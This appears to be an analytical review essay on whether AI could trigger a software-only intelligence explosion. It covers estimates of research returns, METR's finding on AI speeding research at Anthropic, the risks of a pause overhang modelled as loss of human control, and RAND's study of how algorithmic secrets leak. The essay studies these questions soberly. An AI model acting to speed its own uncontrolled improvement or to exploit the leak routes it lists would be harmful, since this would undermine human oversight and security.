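For the numerator, Cunningham and colleagues use the estimate of threefold algorithmic progress per year. For the denominator, they assume that research inputs also tripled each year, because staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips grew about 3.3-fold. This gives r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, exactly the threshold. With Epoch AI's estimate of tenfold algorithmic progress, r would be 2.1.

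The research inputs are at least as uncertain. A forum post, *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, estimates that algorithms improve three- to fourfold a year while labour grows 1.6-fold and hardware fourfold. The labour figure is adjusted because doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the research done. The value of r depends on how much of the progress came from labour. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year and labour accounts for all of it, r = ln 3.5 / ln 1.6, or about 2.7. If labour and hardware mattered equally, r is about 1.35 for the two together. But only labour grows in a software-only explosion, which halves the effective value to about 0.7. The same growth figures are therefore consistent with either a very rapid explosion or none.

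These estimates concern a future in which AI does all the research. At present it mostly assists people, so Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the existing loop is strong enough to sustain itself. The condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

r × (extra research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability per unit of ln A) > 1

The points are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public scale built with the Rosetta Stone method. Across past models, multiplying training compute by 2.7 (one unit of its natural logarithm) goes with about 6.5 more points. The calculation assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. With r = 1, each extra point must then raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

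Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models to estimate how much engineers' productivity actually rises with each point a model gains. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Staff at Anthropic have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9% per point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is very likely too high, but they expect the gain per point to be rising.

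The result depends heavily on r, so it is less reassuring than it looks. At r = 2.1, the requirement falls to about 7% per point, and 9% would be enough. But research inputs have also been growing faster lately, which lowers r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation can't settle the question until companies publish better figures for both.

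In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas on Cunningham and colleagues' figures it would need to be less than twice as strong. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* lists Naam's main reasons: AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process, each increase in its ability should speed up research by less than the last, and further progress will need exponentially more compute and money. Naam also argued in September 2026 that there was no sign yet of faster progress. METR's findings in November weakened that argument, but it was the least important of the four, because progress can speed up for a while without becoming self-sustaining.

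### Compute for experiments

An AI researcher running on a fixed stock of chips needs some of them to test its ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model. If the 5.8 million copies in the example used all the chips, none would be left for experiments.

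How serious this is depends on whether researchers can make up for missing experiments. If they can, by choosing their tests better or learning more from small ones, r could stay high with no new chips. If every improvement needs a certain amount of testing, adding researchers beyond some point only leaves more of them waiting for compute. Economists would call labour and compute substitutes in the first case and complements in the second. A study of how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of the two was inconclusive about which case applies.

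How far capability could rise without more hardware is probably the largest source of disagreement. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes a scenario with a million AIs, each better than the best human researcher, and reports that experts disagree widely about how much these AIs would speed up AI progress. Some expect several years of progress in a single year, while others expect something to block the feedback loop of AIs improving AI. The essay calls for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. As a cheaper substitute, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

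### Data

Better algorithms may also depend on better data, which copies of an AI can't always produce just by thinking. Checking a proof or a program is usually easier than writing one, so AI can generate large numbers of mathematical problems and solutions, keep the ones that pass a check, and use them to train the next model. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that optimists expect this progress to spread to other fields after AI automates its own software research and then discovers a way to learn as efficiently as people do. It would then need only a little real-world data to master a new field.

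The middle step is the doubtful one, because AI may need a fundamentally new approach to learn as much from each example as people do, and nobody knows whether automated research would find one. Without it, a software-only loop could improve AI a great deal at mathematics and coding, but much less at work where checking an answer takes months or requires a human expert.

Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a difference between narrow and broad capabilities. The loop needs only the narrow ones that are useful for improving algorithms, so AI research could accelerate without a matching acceleration in the rest of the economy. They also argue that better filtering of web text looks like a one-off gain, but that developers may be able to keep producing data for later stages of training, including practice environments for reinforcement learning, which AI could help to build. They therefore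 think data limits AI research less than it limits everything else.

### Algorithms that need larger runs

If many past improvements paid off only because training runs kept growing, as the MIT group's experiments suggest, then estimates of r from those years are too high for a world with fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. They ask what would happen if effective compute were not A × C but

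E = min(A, C) × C

so that better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available compute. With C fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises E from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to a million then adds nothing. In such a world, automated researchers could produce a series of brilliant algorithms that nobody has enough chips to benefit from.

They also suggest a less pessimistic explanation, which is that developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. A company that expects ten times as much compute next year looks for methods that will work at that size and has little reason to look for others. If its compute stopped growing, it would presumably look for methods that work with the compute it has. Nobody can tell from past data how many such methods exist. Forethought thinks scale-dependence is only weak evidence against extrapolating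 past rates of algorithmic progress, and that it could support either side of the argument about an explosion.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that the problem is real but argues it is small. The size of the error depends on how long a company waits before measuring an improvement. Suppose a method saves 10% of compute when a company discovers it, but reduces compute by a factor of four once training runs are a thousand times larger. If the company measures the saving only at the larger scale, nearly all of the measured gain comes from the extra compute and would not exist on fixed hardware. Davidson thinks companies actually compare each new model with the previous one, so compute grows only a few-fold between measurements.

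Davidson's worked example uses invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. From the scaling curve for the 2025 methods, it works out that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. It concludes that its algorithms improved by a factor of

10^26 / (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3

To remove the effect of the larger run, the company should train a model with its 2026 methods on 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 amount. This smaller model is weaker than the one from the larger run, and the 2025 methods would have needed only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it. The improvement at constant compute is therefore a factor of 2.5.

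Because r is a ratio of growth rates, the correction depends on the logarithms of these factors, which are 1.2 and 0.92. It lowers r by about a quarter, which is much less than the thousandfold scale-up would suggest, but still matters because r may be close to 1. An uncorrected estimate of 1.2 for r would fall to about 0.9, and by the earlier table, ten doublings would then take seven years instead of three.

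Davidson's reply is weak because it assumes the numbers that make the correction small. If the 2026 methods were worth only a factor of 1.5 on the smaller run, r would fall by two-thirds. Davidson has asked AI companies to publish the comparison, which they could do fairly easily, since training a model with new methods at last year's scale costs much less than training a new flagship model. Davidson's argument also applies only to estimates that use companies' year-to-year comparisons. The threefold figure that Cunningham and colleagues use comes from models released over more than a decade, and scale-dependence may inflate it more.

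### Anthropic's speed-up

The strongest evidence that AI already accelerates AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concludes that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the factor is 1.9 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's range is 1.3 to 3 when it includes uncertainties that are harder to measure.

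METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It estimates very roughly that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check either conclusion. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment and has no confidence in that conclusion.

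If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If training compute and algorithms used to contribute equally to capability, and compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three. If labour and experiments matter equally to algorithms, and experiments don't speed up, labour must rise by the square of that improvement, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's final guess is that research labour is now worth about ten times what it would be without AI.

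In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own productivity gain at about twelvefold, which seems to lend Cotra's figure only slight support. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a gain for one person is not the same gain for the company. Cotra's figure also assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, but whether they are substitutes or complements is unsettled. If the assumption is right, a tenfold increase in labour has only doubled the pace, which counts against an explosion.

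Other factors may explain at least part of the acceleration. METR notes that its index may exaggerate the real improvement because it tests tasks with easily checked answers, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several possible causes of an earlier jump in Anthropic's scores. The company might have caught up with its rivals, used an unusually large training run, or taught its models general skills that help on many tests. METR's finding on training compute is evidence against a large run as the cause of the later acceleration, but it does not rule out general skills. A better training method can also speed up progress for a time without AI systems helping with the research, as the shift to reasoning models may have done in 2024.

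Some of the apparent speed-up in research may also come from more hardware. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but training compute was still growing, and companies also use compute for experiments and for running their AI assistants. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a blog post by an OpenAI employee, reports sceptics' objection that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. If the sceptics are right, a company with fixed hardware would see a smaller speed-up than Anthropic has.

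Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Both results could be right, because the companies measure progress differently and one may be further along in using AI for research. But one company's result is weak evidence about the whole industry, especially when a close rival did not find the same thing.

Even so, METR's finding should raise the probability of a strong feedback loop. In August 2025, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. A little over a year later, one leading company is at about twice its old pace, and its lead in unreleased models means outsiders would see the change late. The finding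 can't show how long such a pace would last if the supply of chips stopped growing.

### Limits to efficiency

Any feedback loop must end when algorithms approach the best that is physically or mathematically possible. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) make the distance to this limit one of their model's main parameters, alongside the initial boost from automating research, the losses from having many researchers work in parallel, and r. A high r makes progress fast, but a nearby limit would keep the total gain small.

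Some parts of an AI system have a clear limit. If the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip reach 50% of its theoretical speed, they can become at most twice as fast. One part can also limit the gains from improving another. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI researchers learn to do one of them with almost no compute. Training becomes only about twice as efficient, and any further gain has to come from the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI also learns to improve the part that holds it back.

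Other parts have turned out to have much room for improvement. By the same paper's count, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was therefore far from the limit in 2019, but this doesn't show that today's much more refined systems have as much room left.

The human brain is an efficient learner, so it gives a rough idea of how far capability could rise on existing hardware. Estimates of its computing power differ by several orders of magnitude, but suppose it does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so a skilled adult has used about 10^24 FLOP in a lifetime of learning. The training run at the start of this section used 10^26. If a learning algorithm as good as the brain's could run on computer chips, developers could train a system with the abilities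 of a skilled adult using a hundredth of that compute. If the brain does only 10^13 FLOP per second, they would need a ten-thousandth of it, and if the brain does 10^17, they would need the same amount as the training run.

When running at 10 tokens a second, however, each copy in the example uses 2 × 10^12 FLOP per second, 500 times less than the brain on the central assumption. Current models already take little compute to run by this standard, at least if they don't need too many tokens for each task. The brain's apparent advantage is in learning, especially from little data. A person hears or reads perhaps a few hundred million words while growing up, while large language models train on trillions.

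An AI system could need more computation than the brain or less. The figure of 10^24 leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain before any individual was born, so a system that starts from nothing may need more. But the brain also has to fit in a skull, run on about 20 watts and use slow cells, and a system without these constraints may need less. Every person also has to learn from the beginning, whereas a developer trains a model once and then copies it.

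Suppose the central assumption is right and a hundredfold improvement in training efficiency is available. Without any new chips, the developer could then get from 10^26 FLOP what would take 10^28 with current methods. At the earlier figure of 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm, this is worth about 30 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, nearly twice the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The improvement would take about four years at the threefold yearly rate, though a strong feedback loop could shorten that considerably.

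## Whether progress jumps when a pause ends

The developer in the last example had a fixed number of chips. During a pause on frontier AI development, developers would stop training stronger models, but the world would probably keep making more and better chips. The most common argument against a pause is that this pause overhang would make AI capabilities jump as soon as the pause ended, leaving people little time to adapt.

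A jump after a pause could be worse than steady progress. Safety researchers learn from studying the strongest available models, and during a pause they would have no new ones to study. Governments, auditors and the public would also miss the chance to get used to the intermediate models. A pause might add time for safety research now but leave less of it later, when nearly dangerous systems exist. The later time is probably more useful, because those systems resemble the ones that matter most and can help with the research.

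The argument needs a large jump, and the jump has to do more harm than the pause did good.

### Catch-up and resumption

AI Impacts describes two simplified models of what happens after a pause. In the catch-up model, the level developers could reach keeps rising during the pause, and they jump to that level as soon as the rules allow. In the resumption model, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a two-year pause delays all later progress by two years. The actual outcome would presumably be somewhere in between.

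Suppose the largest training run normally grows fourfold a year, and a pause stops this growth for two years. Under full catch-up, the first run after the pause is 4² = 16 times as large as the last one before it. Under pure resumption there is no jump. If developers recover a fraction f of the growth they lost (on a logarithmic scale), a pause of t years ends with a jump of

4^(f × t)

and delays later progress by (1 − f) × t years. The table shows a two-year pause, with the last run before it counted as 1.

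| | Largest run when the pause ends | Largest run a year later | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 16 | 64 | none |
| Full catch-up (f = 1) | 16 | 64 | none |
| Half recovered (f = 0.5) | 4 | 16 | 1 year |
| Pure resumption (f = 0) | 1 | 4 | 2 years |

A 16-fold jump in compute adds about 18 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the earlier figure of 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. That is slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold jump adds about 9 points. Short delays hardly matter, because after a six-week delay like Anthropic's, compute would jump by only 17% even with full catch-up.

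The more progress jumps after a pause, the less lasting delay the pause causes. It is therefore hard to object both that a pause would leave a company permanently behind and that progress would leap straight back. A leading company that pauses alone for two years loses two years of its lead if its progress resumes where it stopped, but regains most of those two years if its progress catches up.

These figures count only compute. If the rule restricts large training runs but not research, algorithms keep improving. At threefold a year, they add a factor of 9 over two years, and effective compute could jump by a factor of 16 × 9 = 144. Some opponents of a pause expect a far larger jump. One of their calculations for a three-year pause multiplies a 64-fold gain from better chips by a 64-fold gain from better algorithms and an eightfold rise in spending, to get about 32,000. It assumes that Nvidia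 releases a new generation of graphics cards every year, each four times as good as the last. Nvidia's recent generations have come about two years apart, so the 64-fold gain from chips is much too high.

### What a large jump requires

Progress jumps only if the restriction ends suddenly or someone evades it. A law can end suddenly if it expires, a court strikes it down, or the government repeals it out of alarm at a rival's progress, like the alarm the Soviet satellite Sputnik caused in the United States. AI Impacts advises governments to plan for what follows a ceiling on training runs, perhaps by raising the ceiling gradually. In the example, a government could let the largest run grow eightfold each year after the pause. Developers would return to their old path after four years without a jump, because four years of eightfold growth equal six years of fourfold growth (8⁴ = 4⁶).

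Governments rarely drop a regulation all at once. The coalition that passed it usually still exists when the regulation comes up for renewal, and the industry it restricts may have weakened. In 1974, American scientists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar the following year replaced the moratorium with strict guidelines, so research resumed under tighter rules than before. This kind of history suggests that a pause under domestic law would end gradually, but it is weaker evidence about an agreement between rival powers, because each has a strong reason to leave as soon as the other does.

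Developers also need chips that they can quickly switch to training, and this condition is fairly easy to meet. During a pause, most chips would presumably be running existing models for customers, but a company can move them to training within days if it accepts less revenue for a few months.

Other surpluses take longer to use. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a forum post, treats investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency as separate overhangs, each with its own size and speed of use. Investors can commit money in weeks, but a data centre may take more than a year to build, and a better chip design has no effect until a factory produces it. Chips already installed can contribute to a sudden jump, while unspent money mostly contributes to faster growth over the following years.

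A full jump also assumes that developers can skip the intermediate models. AI Impacts expects a training run of 10^28 FLOP to go better if the developer did one of 10^27 a year earlier, though it does not know how much better. Since methods that work in small runs can fail in large ones, a careful developer would probably work up to the largest size through several runs. If that took a year, the largest run would grow 64-fold in that time instead of fourfold. This is still very fast, but it leaves time to test the intermediate models.

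AI progress also helps produce further progress, because new models bring in revenue, investors, staff and data, and help with research. AI Impacts concludes that a pause would interrupt these feedback loops, making full catch-up less realistic. But the interruption would be only partial, because existing models would keep earning money and helping researchers. AI systems are also far more useful for research now than in 2023, when AI Impacts wrote this.

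Chip production is the most disputed condition. Critics of the overhang argument say that a pause would reduce demand for AI chips, so manufacturers would spend less on research and new factories, and fewer people would enter the field. They argue that if manufacturers were cautious about expanding in a boom, as the 2023 chip shortage suggests, they should be more cautious during a pause. Defenders reply that caution may not explain the shortage, because factories take years to build even when manufacturers are confident, and Nvidia, as a near-monopolist, could profit from keeping supply tight. They add that during a pause customers would still want chips for existing AI models, robots and games.

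The defenders' case has become stronger as companies use more chips for inference. Over two years, most new chips would come from orders and factories already under way. Over ten years, investors would have to keep paying for data centres without the prospect of better models to run in them. The size of the jump depends heavily on whether spending keeps growing. Suppose chips give 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and growth in spending accounts for the rest of the fourfold increase. If developers' training budgets stop growing during the pause and do not rise when it ends, two years of better chips allow only about a twofold jump (1.4²).

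### Whether a jump would outweigh the pause

Even if progress does jump when a pause ends, the jump may take back less time than the pause gained. If dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived next year, a two-year pause delays it by at least a year. The critics therefore treat the jump as a side effect and want strong evidence before concluding that it outweighs the delay.

Whether a pause helps safety research depends heavily on how fast developers catch up afterward. Suppose that without a pause, developers would take 18 months to get from nearly dangerous models to superintelligence, and that these are the most valuable months for safety work. If they take 12 months after a two-year pause, safety researchers gain 24 months and lose 6 of the most valuable ones, so the pause does harm only if each lost month was worth more than four months of the pause. If developers take just 2 months,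 researchers lose 16 valuable months, and the pause does harm if each was worth more than a month and a half of the pause.

The critics think a catch-up within a few months is unlikely, because large projects contain many steps that must be done in sequence. That seems right for people working at their normal pace, but it is less certain if AI systems do the research, since a strong feedback loop could shorten many of those steps. The harm from an overhang therefore depends partly on the returns parameter r, which nobody can yet estimate well.

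Some commenters instead object that a ceiling on large language models might push researchers towards designs that are harder to understand and oversee. The critics doubt that a government would accidentally steer companies towards a more productive approach than the one they chose themselves. But an approach less productive today could still become attractive if it avoids the ceiling.

### Pauses in other technologies

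In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts did a rough historical test of the catch-up model by looking for overhangs in several hundred graphs of technological progress. The graphs came from a database with 135 entries, mostly on production and cost, and from 21 case studies of how smoothly technologies had improved. To count as an overhang, a graph had to show a clear trend, a halt, and then rapid growth back to the trend. An outside event such as a war or a law had to cause the halt, and better inputs had to drive the recovery.

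The closest match to a jump after a pause was the land speed record. It rose little between 1939 and 1963, then rose quickly for two years. The Second World War had moved industry to other work, but engineers kept improving engines and developed the jet. Once private buyers could get jet engines, they put them in cars. Even then, the record did not quite return to its old trend, and it soon stalled again.

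Progress in fibre-optic cables and particle accelerators slowed when existing designs reached their limits and sped up when engineers found new ones, so the jumps on their graphs are not evidence of catch-up after a pause. Heninger also considered America's ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. There are no good figures for production costs, but people drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that costs fell suddenly. Advocates of looser safety rules for nuclear power hope to cut construction costs tenfold, to the level of the 1960s. If they expected progress to catch up fully, they would extend the falling trend of the 1960s to the present and predict a millionfold cut.

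A reader suggested warships as a counterexample. The Washington Naval Treaty limited the main naval powers from the 1920s until 1936, while aircraft kept improving. The United States entered the Second World War with about eight aircraft carriers and built dozens more. By the reader's count, which gives less weight to small carriers, the carrier fleet grew eightfold in about four years. Heninger then looked at the total tonnage of the great powers' navies. There seemed to be an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy but not for the others, though some of the figures were wrong by about a factor of ten. A naval history blogger added that America would have built many ships in any war with Japan. The treaty's effect can't be separated from the war's in this case, but a pause between rivals could end in a similar way.

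Heninger concludes that progress after an AI pause would be more likely to resume at a similar or slower rate than to jump. The evidence for this is limited, because outside events rarely stop a technology while its inputs keep improving, and only a handful of the several hundred graphs test that situation. A commenter on AI Impacts' site also objects that most technologies are held back by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be held back by compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause.

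Heninger answers that AI is one of the main markets for the chips it uses. Racing cars buy almost no jet engines, so a halt in record attempts could not slow progress in jet engines, but a halt in AI could slow progress in chips. This argument is strongest for a ban on all AI. If only large training runs were banned, companies would still buy chips for inference, which makes AI more like the racing cars than Heninger assumed. The historical record gives good reason not to expect full catch-up by default, but it has too few cases to rule it out.

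### When faster progress lowers risk

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of limits on frontier AI to find conditions in which rapid progress after a pause makes the world safer. Both sides of this debate usually assume that such progress is dangerous.

The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. Both numbers are illustrative guesses from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Other forecasters put the danger much lower.

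The danger has two sources. State hazard is the risk per month of having a model of a given ability in the world. Step hazard is the risk of moving to a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both. At any moment the hazard per month is

[h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S)

where F is capability, h is the state hazard at that capability, v is the speed of progress, k is the step hazard for each unit of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75% corresponds to H = 1.39.

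In the model, compute doubles every six months, even during a pause, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. After a 12-month pause at the start, the developer has four times the compute it would otherwise have had at the same level of capability, so it moves twice as fast. This speed advantage shrinks to 1.35 times by the end of the period. The developer goes through the whole range of capability in 11.2 months instead of 18 and finishes 5.2 months late, so it recovers 57% of the lost time. This is a partial catch-up of the kind in the earlier table.

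If safety research achieves nothing, S stays at zero. Twelve months of waiting then add only 0.028 to H, because the first model is not very dangerous. After the pause, the developer moves faster and spends less time with each of the later, more dangerous models, which subtracts 0.201. Total step hazard stays the same because the developer takes the same steps. H therefore falls by 0.173, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.72 percentage points, to about 70%. If compute had not grown during the pause, the probability would have risen by about 0.7 points, so in this model a pause without useful safety research reduces risk only because of the overhang.

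A pause has to start early to reduce risk, because later models are more dangerous to live with and waiting therefore adds more risk. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause leaves risk unchanged if it starts at month 12.8 and raises it if it starts later. If the full-speed period lasts 36 months instead of 18, an initial pause reduces risk by only 2.3 points, and the break-even point is month 30.

When safety research works, the overhang instead raises the risk of catastrophe. Gan's main scenario assumes that a month of research at the usual effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard. A 12-month pause near the start, with research compute moved to safety, then reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 20% if the developer afterwards goes as fast as it can. If the developer returns to its old pace, the chance is 15%, because there is more time to learn before the most dangerous models arrive.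 (The starting dates differ by six weeks, which matters little.) The burst of speed therefore adds about five percentage points of risk, far less than the pause removes.

These results depend on step hazard being proportional to speed. Gan cites the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) on the possibility that hazard rises more than proportionally, so that rapid catch-up could make a pause harmful. Hazard could rise this way if hurried developers skip tests, or if warnings from one model arrive after the next is already running. Suppose the monthly step hazard grows with the square of speed. A developer moving twice as fast then spends half as long on each step but faces four times the monthly risk, so each step is twice as dangerous.

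Gan does not calculate this case, but the paper's formulas can be used to do so. If safety research achieves nothing and the full-speed path still carries a 75% risk, an initial 12-month pause adds about 0.29 of step hazard. That is more than the 0.173 it saved before, and the chance of catastrophe rises to about 78%. The pause breaks even if step hazard grows with roughly the 1.6th power of speed. In this model, whether an overhang is harmful depends on how much more dangerous each advance becomes when developers make it quickly. Nobody has measured this, so the model can't be used to settle the question.

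The main scenario also assumes that the danger ends when the best AI surpasses human experts. If dangerous systems remain after that, the benefit of reaching that point sooner shrinks or disappears.

### Long pauses and agreements between countries

The strongest version of the overhang argument concerns multi-year pauses. In a 2026 paper that Gan cites, Bostrom lists a compute or algorithm overhang among the ways a pause could backfire. In the extreme case, a pause lasts until consumer hardware can run dangerous models, and then nobody can control them.

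The AI Futures Project calls unused compute "dry tinder" that could cause a very fast takeoff when an international agreement dissolves. It worries less about a pause in the United States alone. It estimates that China would catch up in about a year, so an American pause could not last long enough for much unused compute to build up.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates how much faster an intelligence explosion would be under the AI Futures Project's plan, in which the United States and China halt progress in algorithms from about 2030 but keep building chips. Compute grows a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. With the square-root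 rule in Gan's model, it would take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. If a software-only explosion is possible, people would have very little time to react under either assumption.

The plan could also build up an overhang of algorithms. Researchers would publish their work, and an international body would decide which methods are too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the agreement could adopt all the forbidden methods at once, and a growing number of companies and countries would own enough chips to try this.

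How much a jump matters depends on what would happen without a pause. Forethought points out that if an ordinary intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can hardly raise the risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion without a pause, and the risk was only 10%, a decade of chip-building during the pause could create a new danger.

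An overhang is dangerous if a pause ends suddenly, and it can also help cause that sudden end. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and one that is six months behind. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to overtake the leader by secretly resuming work. After a year of growing compute it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later. In Gan's example, the agreement is worth keeping for both sides only until month 18.9, or month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. These dates depend on invented payoffs, but the time to respond would shrink in any agreement that lets compute grow while the leader's position stays frozen.

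The AI Futures Project's remedy is for each country to place its data centres where the other can destroy them after a violation. Forethought doubts that a government would destroy the other's data centres, since it would expect to lose its own in return. Forethought leans towards the opposite plan of stopping chip production and letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could later allow more chips if that proved safer, whereas persuading them to destroy chips they already had would be hard. But progress would then come from algorithms, which a secret project can copy much more easily than it can acquire a data centre.

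## Whether algorithmic ideas can be kept secret

An algorithmic insight is a technique or design knowledge that significantly improves AI systems. If insights spread within weeks, a small or secret project can use the best methods without doing the research, and a leading developer's advantage is limited to its chips and staff. If companies can keep insights secret for years, a developer that has them can get far more out of the same number of chips than one that doesn't.

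### What an algorithmic secret looks like

Algorithmic insights are harder to guard than model weights because an insight can fit in a single sentence. The Chinchilla rule, that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, came out of many expensive training runs, but anyone who hears it can remember it and use it. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, is a two-terabyte file. Its owner can keep it on a few protected servers and watch for anyone copying that much data.

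The most detailed study of the problem is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND. It defines insights as new ideas and the know-how for putting them into practice, excluding weights, raw datasets and anything already public. Four properties affect how hard an insight is to guard: how much information it contains, how many employees need it for their work, where it is stored, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. Two others affect how much a thief would want it, namely how well it transfers to other models and how long it stays useful before someone else finds it or something better replaces it.

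The insights in their appendix of examples vary widely in size and in the skill needed to implement them. Gradient clipping, which limits how far one training step can move the weights, takes a sentence to explain and a line or two of code. Low-rank adaptation lets a developer adjust a finished model with less computing power by training a small set of extra numbers instead of changing the original weights. FlashAttention reorganises a Transformer's calculations so that the chip moves less data in and out of memory. The idea can be explained briefly, but writing a fast version takes skilled programming. Some insights are much larger, such as a complete training system with tens of thousands of lines of code.

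Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong relationship between how valuable an insight is and how much information is needed to convey it. The Transformer's attention mechanism is among the most valuable ideas in the field, yet someone could have leaked it in a short conversation. The same insight also tends to exist in several places at once, as code, as an internal document and in the memories of the people who developed it, so securing one copy does little to protect the others. Even a model's weights can reveal some of the methods used to build it.

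The examples in the appendix are all public, so they show what secrets used to look like, and today's may be harder to state briefly. If better data accounts for much of recent progress, as Patel and Han's experiments suggest, part of a developer's advantage may be in huge filtered datasets. Like model weights, these datasets are too large to pass on in conversation, but the method of filtering them might fit on a page.

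### How ideas get out

RAND consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. Before the workshop, the experts filled in worksheets on which attackers could use which routes to an insight and how well various defences would work. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The team combined the experts' yes-or-no ratings into a five-point scale, then compared the attackers' abilities with the strength of the defences to find where its draft security levels were too weak or too strong.

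These scores reflect how many experts considered an attack feasible, not how often it would succeed. The panel was mostly security specialists, with four experts each in security engineering and security leadership and three in human intelligence (spying that works through people). It had only one expert in AI research and one in AI safety, so it was better placed to judge how an idea might leak than what a rival could do with it.

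The study lists 44 routes in nine classes. Ten routes, spread over four of the classes, are ordinary break-ins to software, accounts and access controls. Nine involve surveillance or attacks on networks and devices, and another nine involve physical access to equipment. Seven work through people, five through AI systems, and four through suppliers. RAND had identified 38 of the 44 in an earlier report on protecting weights. Most of the six additions concern what people know, say or leave visible. They include former employees, casual questioning, and screens that a stranger can read.

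The participants worried most about leaks through people. Many leaks happen without a spy, when an employee reveals too much in a conference talk or a chat with friends. The experts also judged that a single amateur with a few days and $1,000 could exploit several routes, since these rely on the company's own mistakes. This suggests that present security is weak, but also that companies can close some of the gaps cheaply.

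A newer risk is that an internal coding assistant with access to all of a company's code might show employees material from projects they aren't allowed to see. As AI takes over more research, fewer people may need to know each secret, but AI systems will need access to more of them.

### Five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five security levels, each designed to defend against a stronger attacker than the last. The levels are cumulative, so a company at level 4 also meets the requirements of levels 1 to 3.

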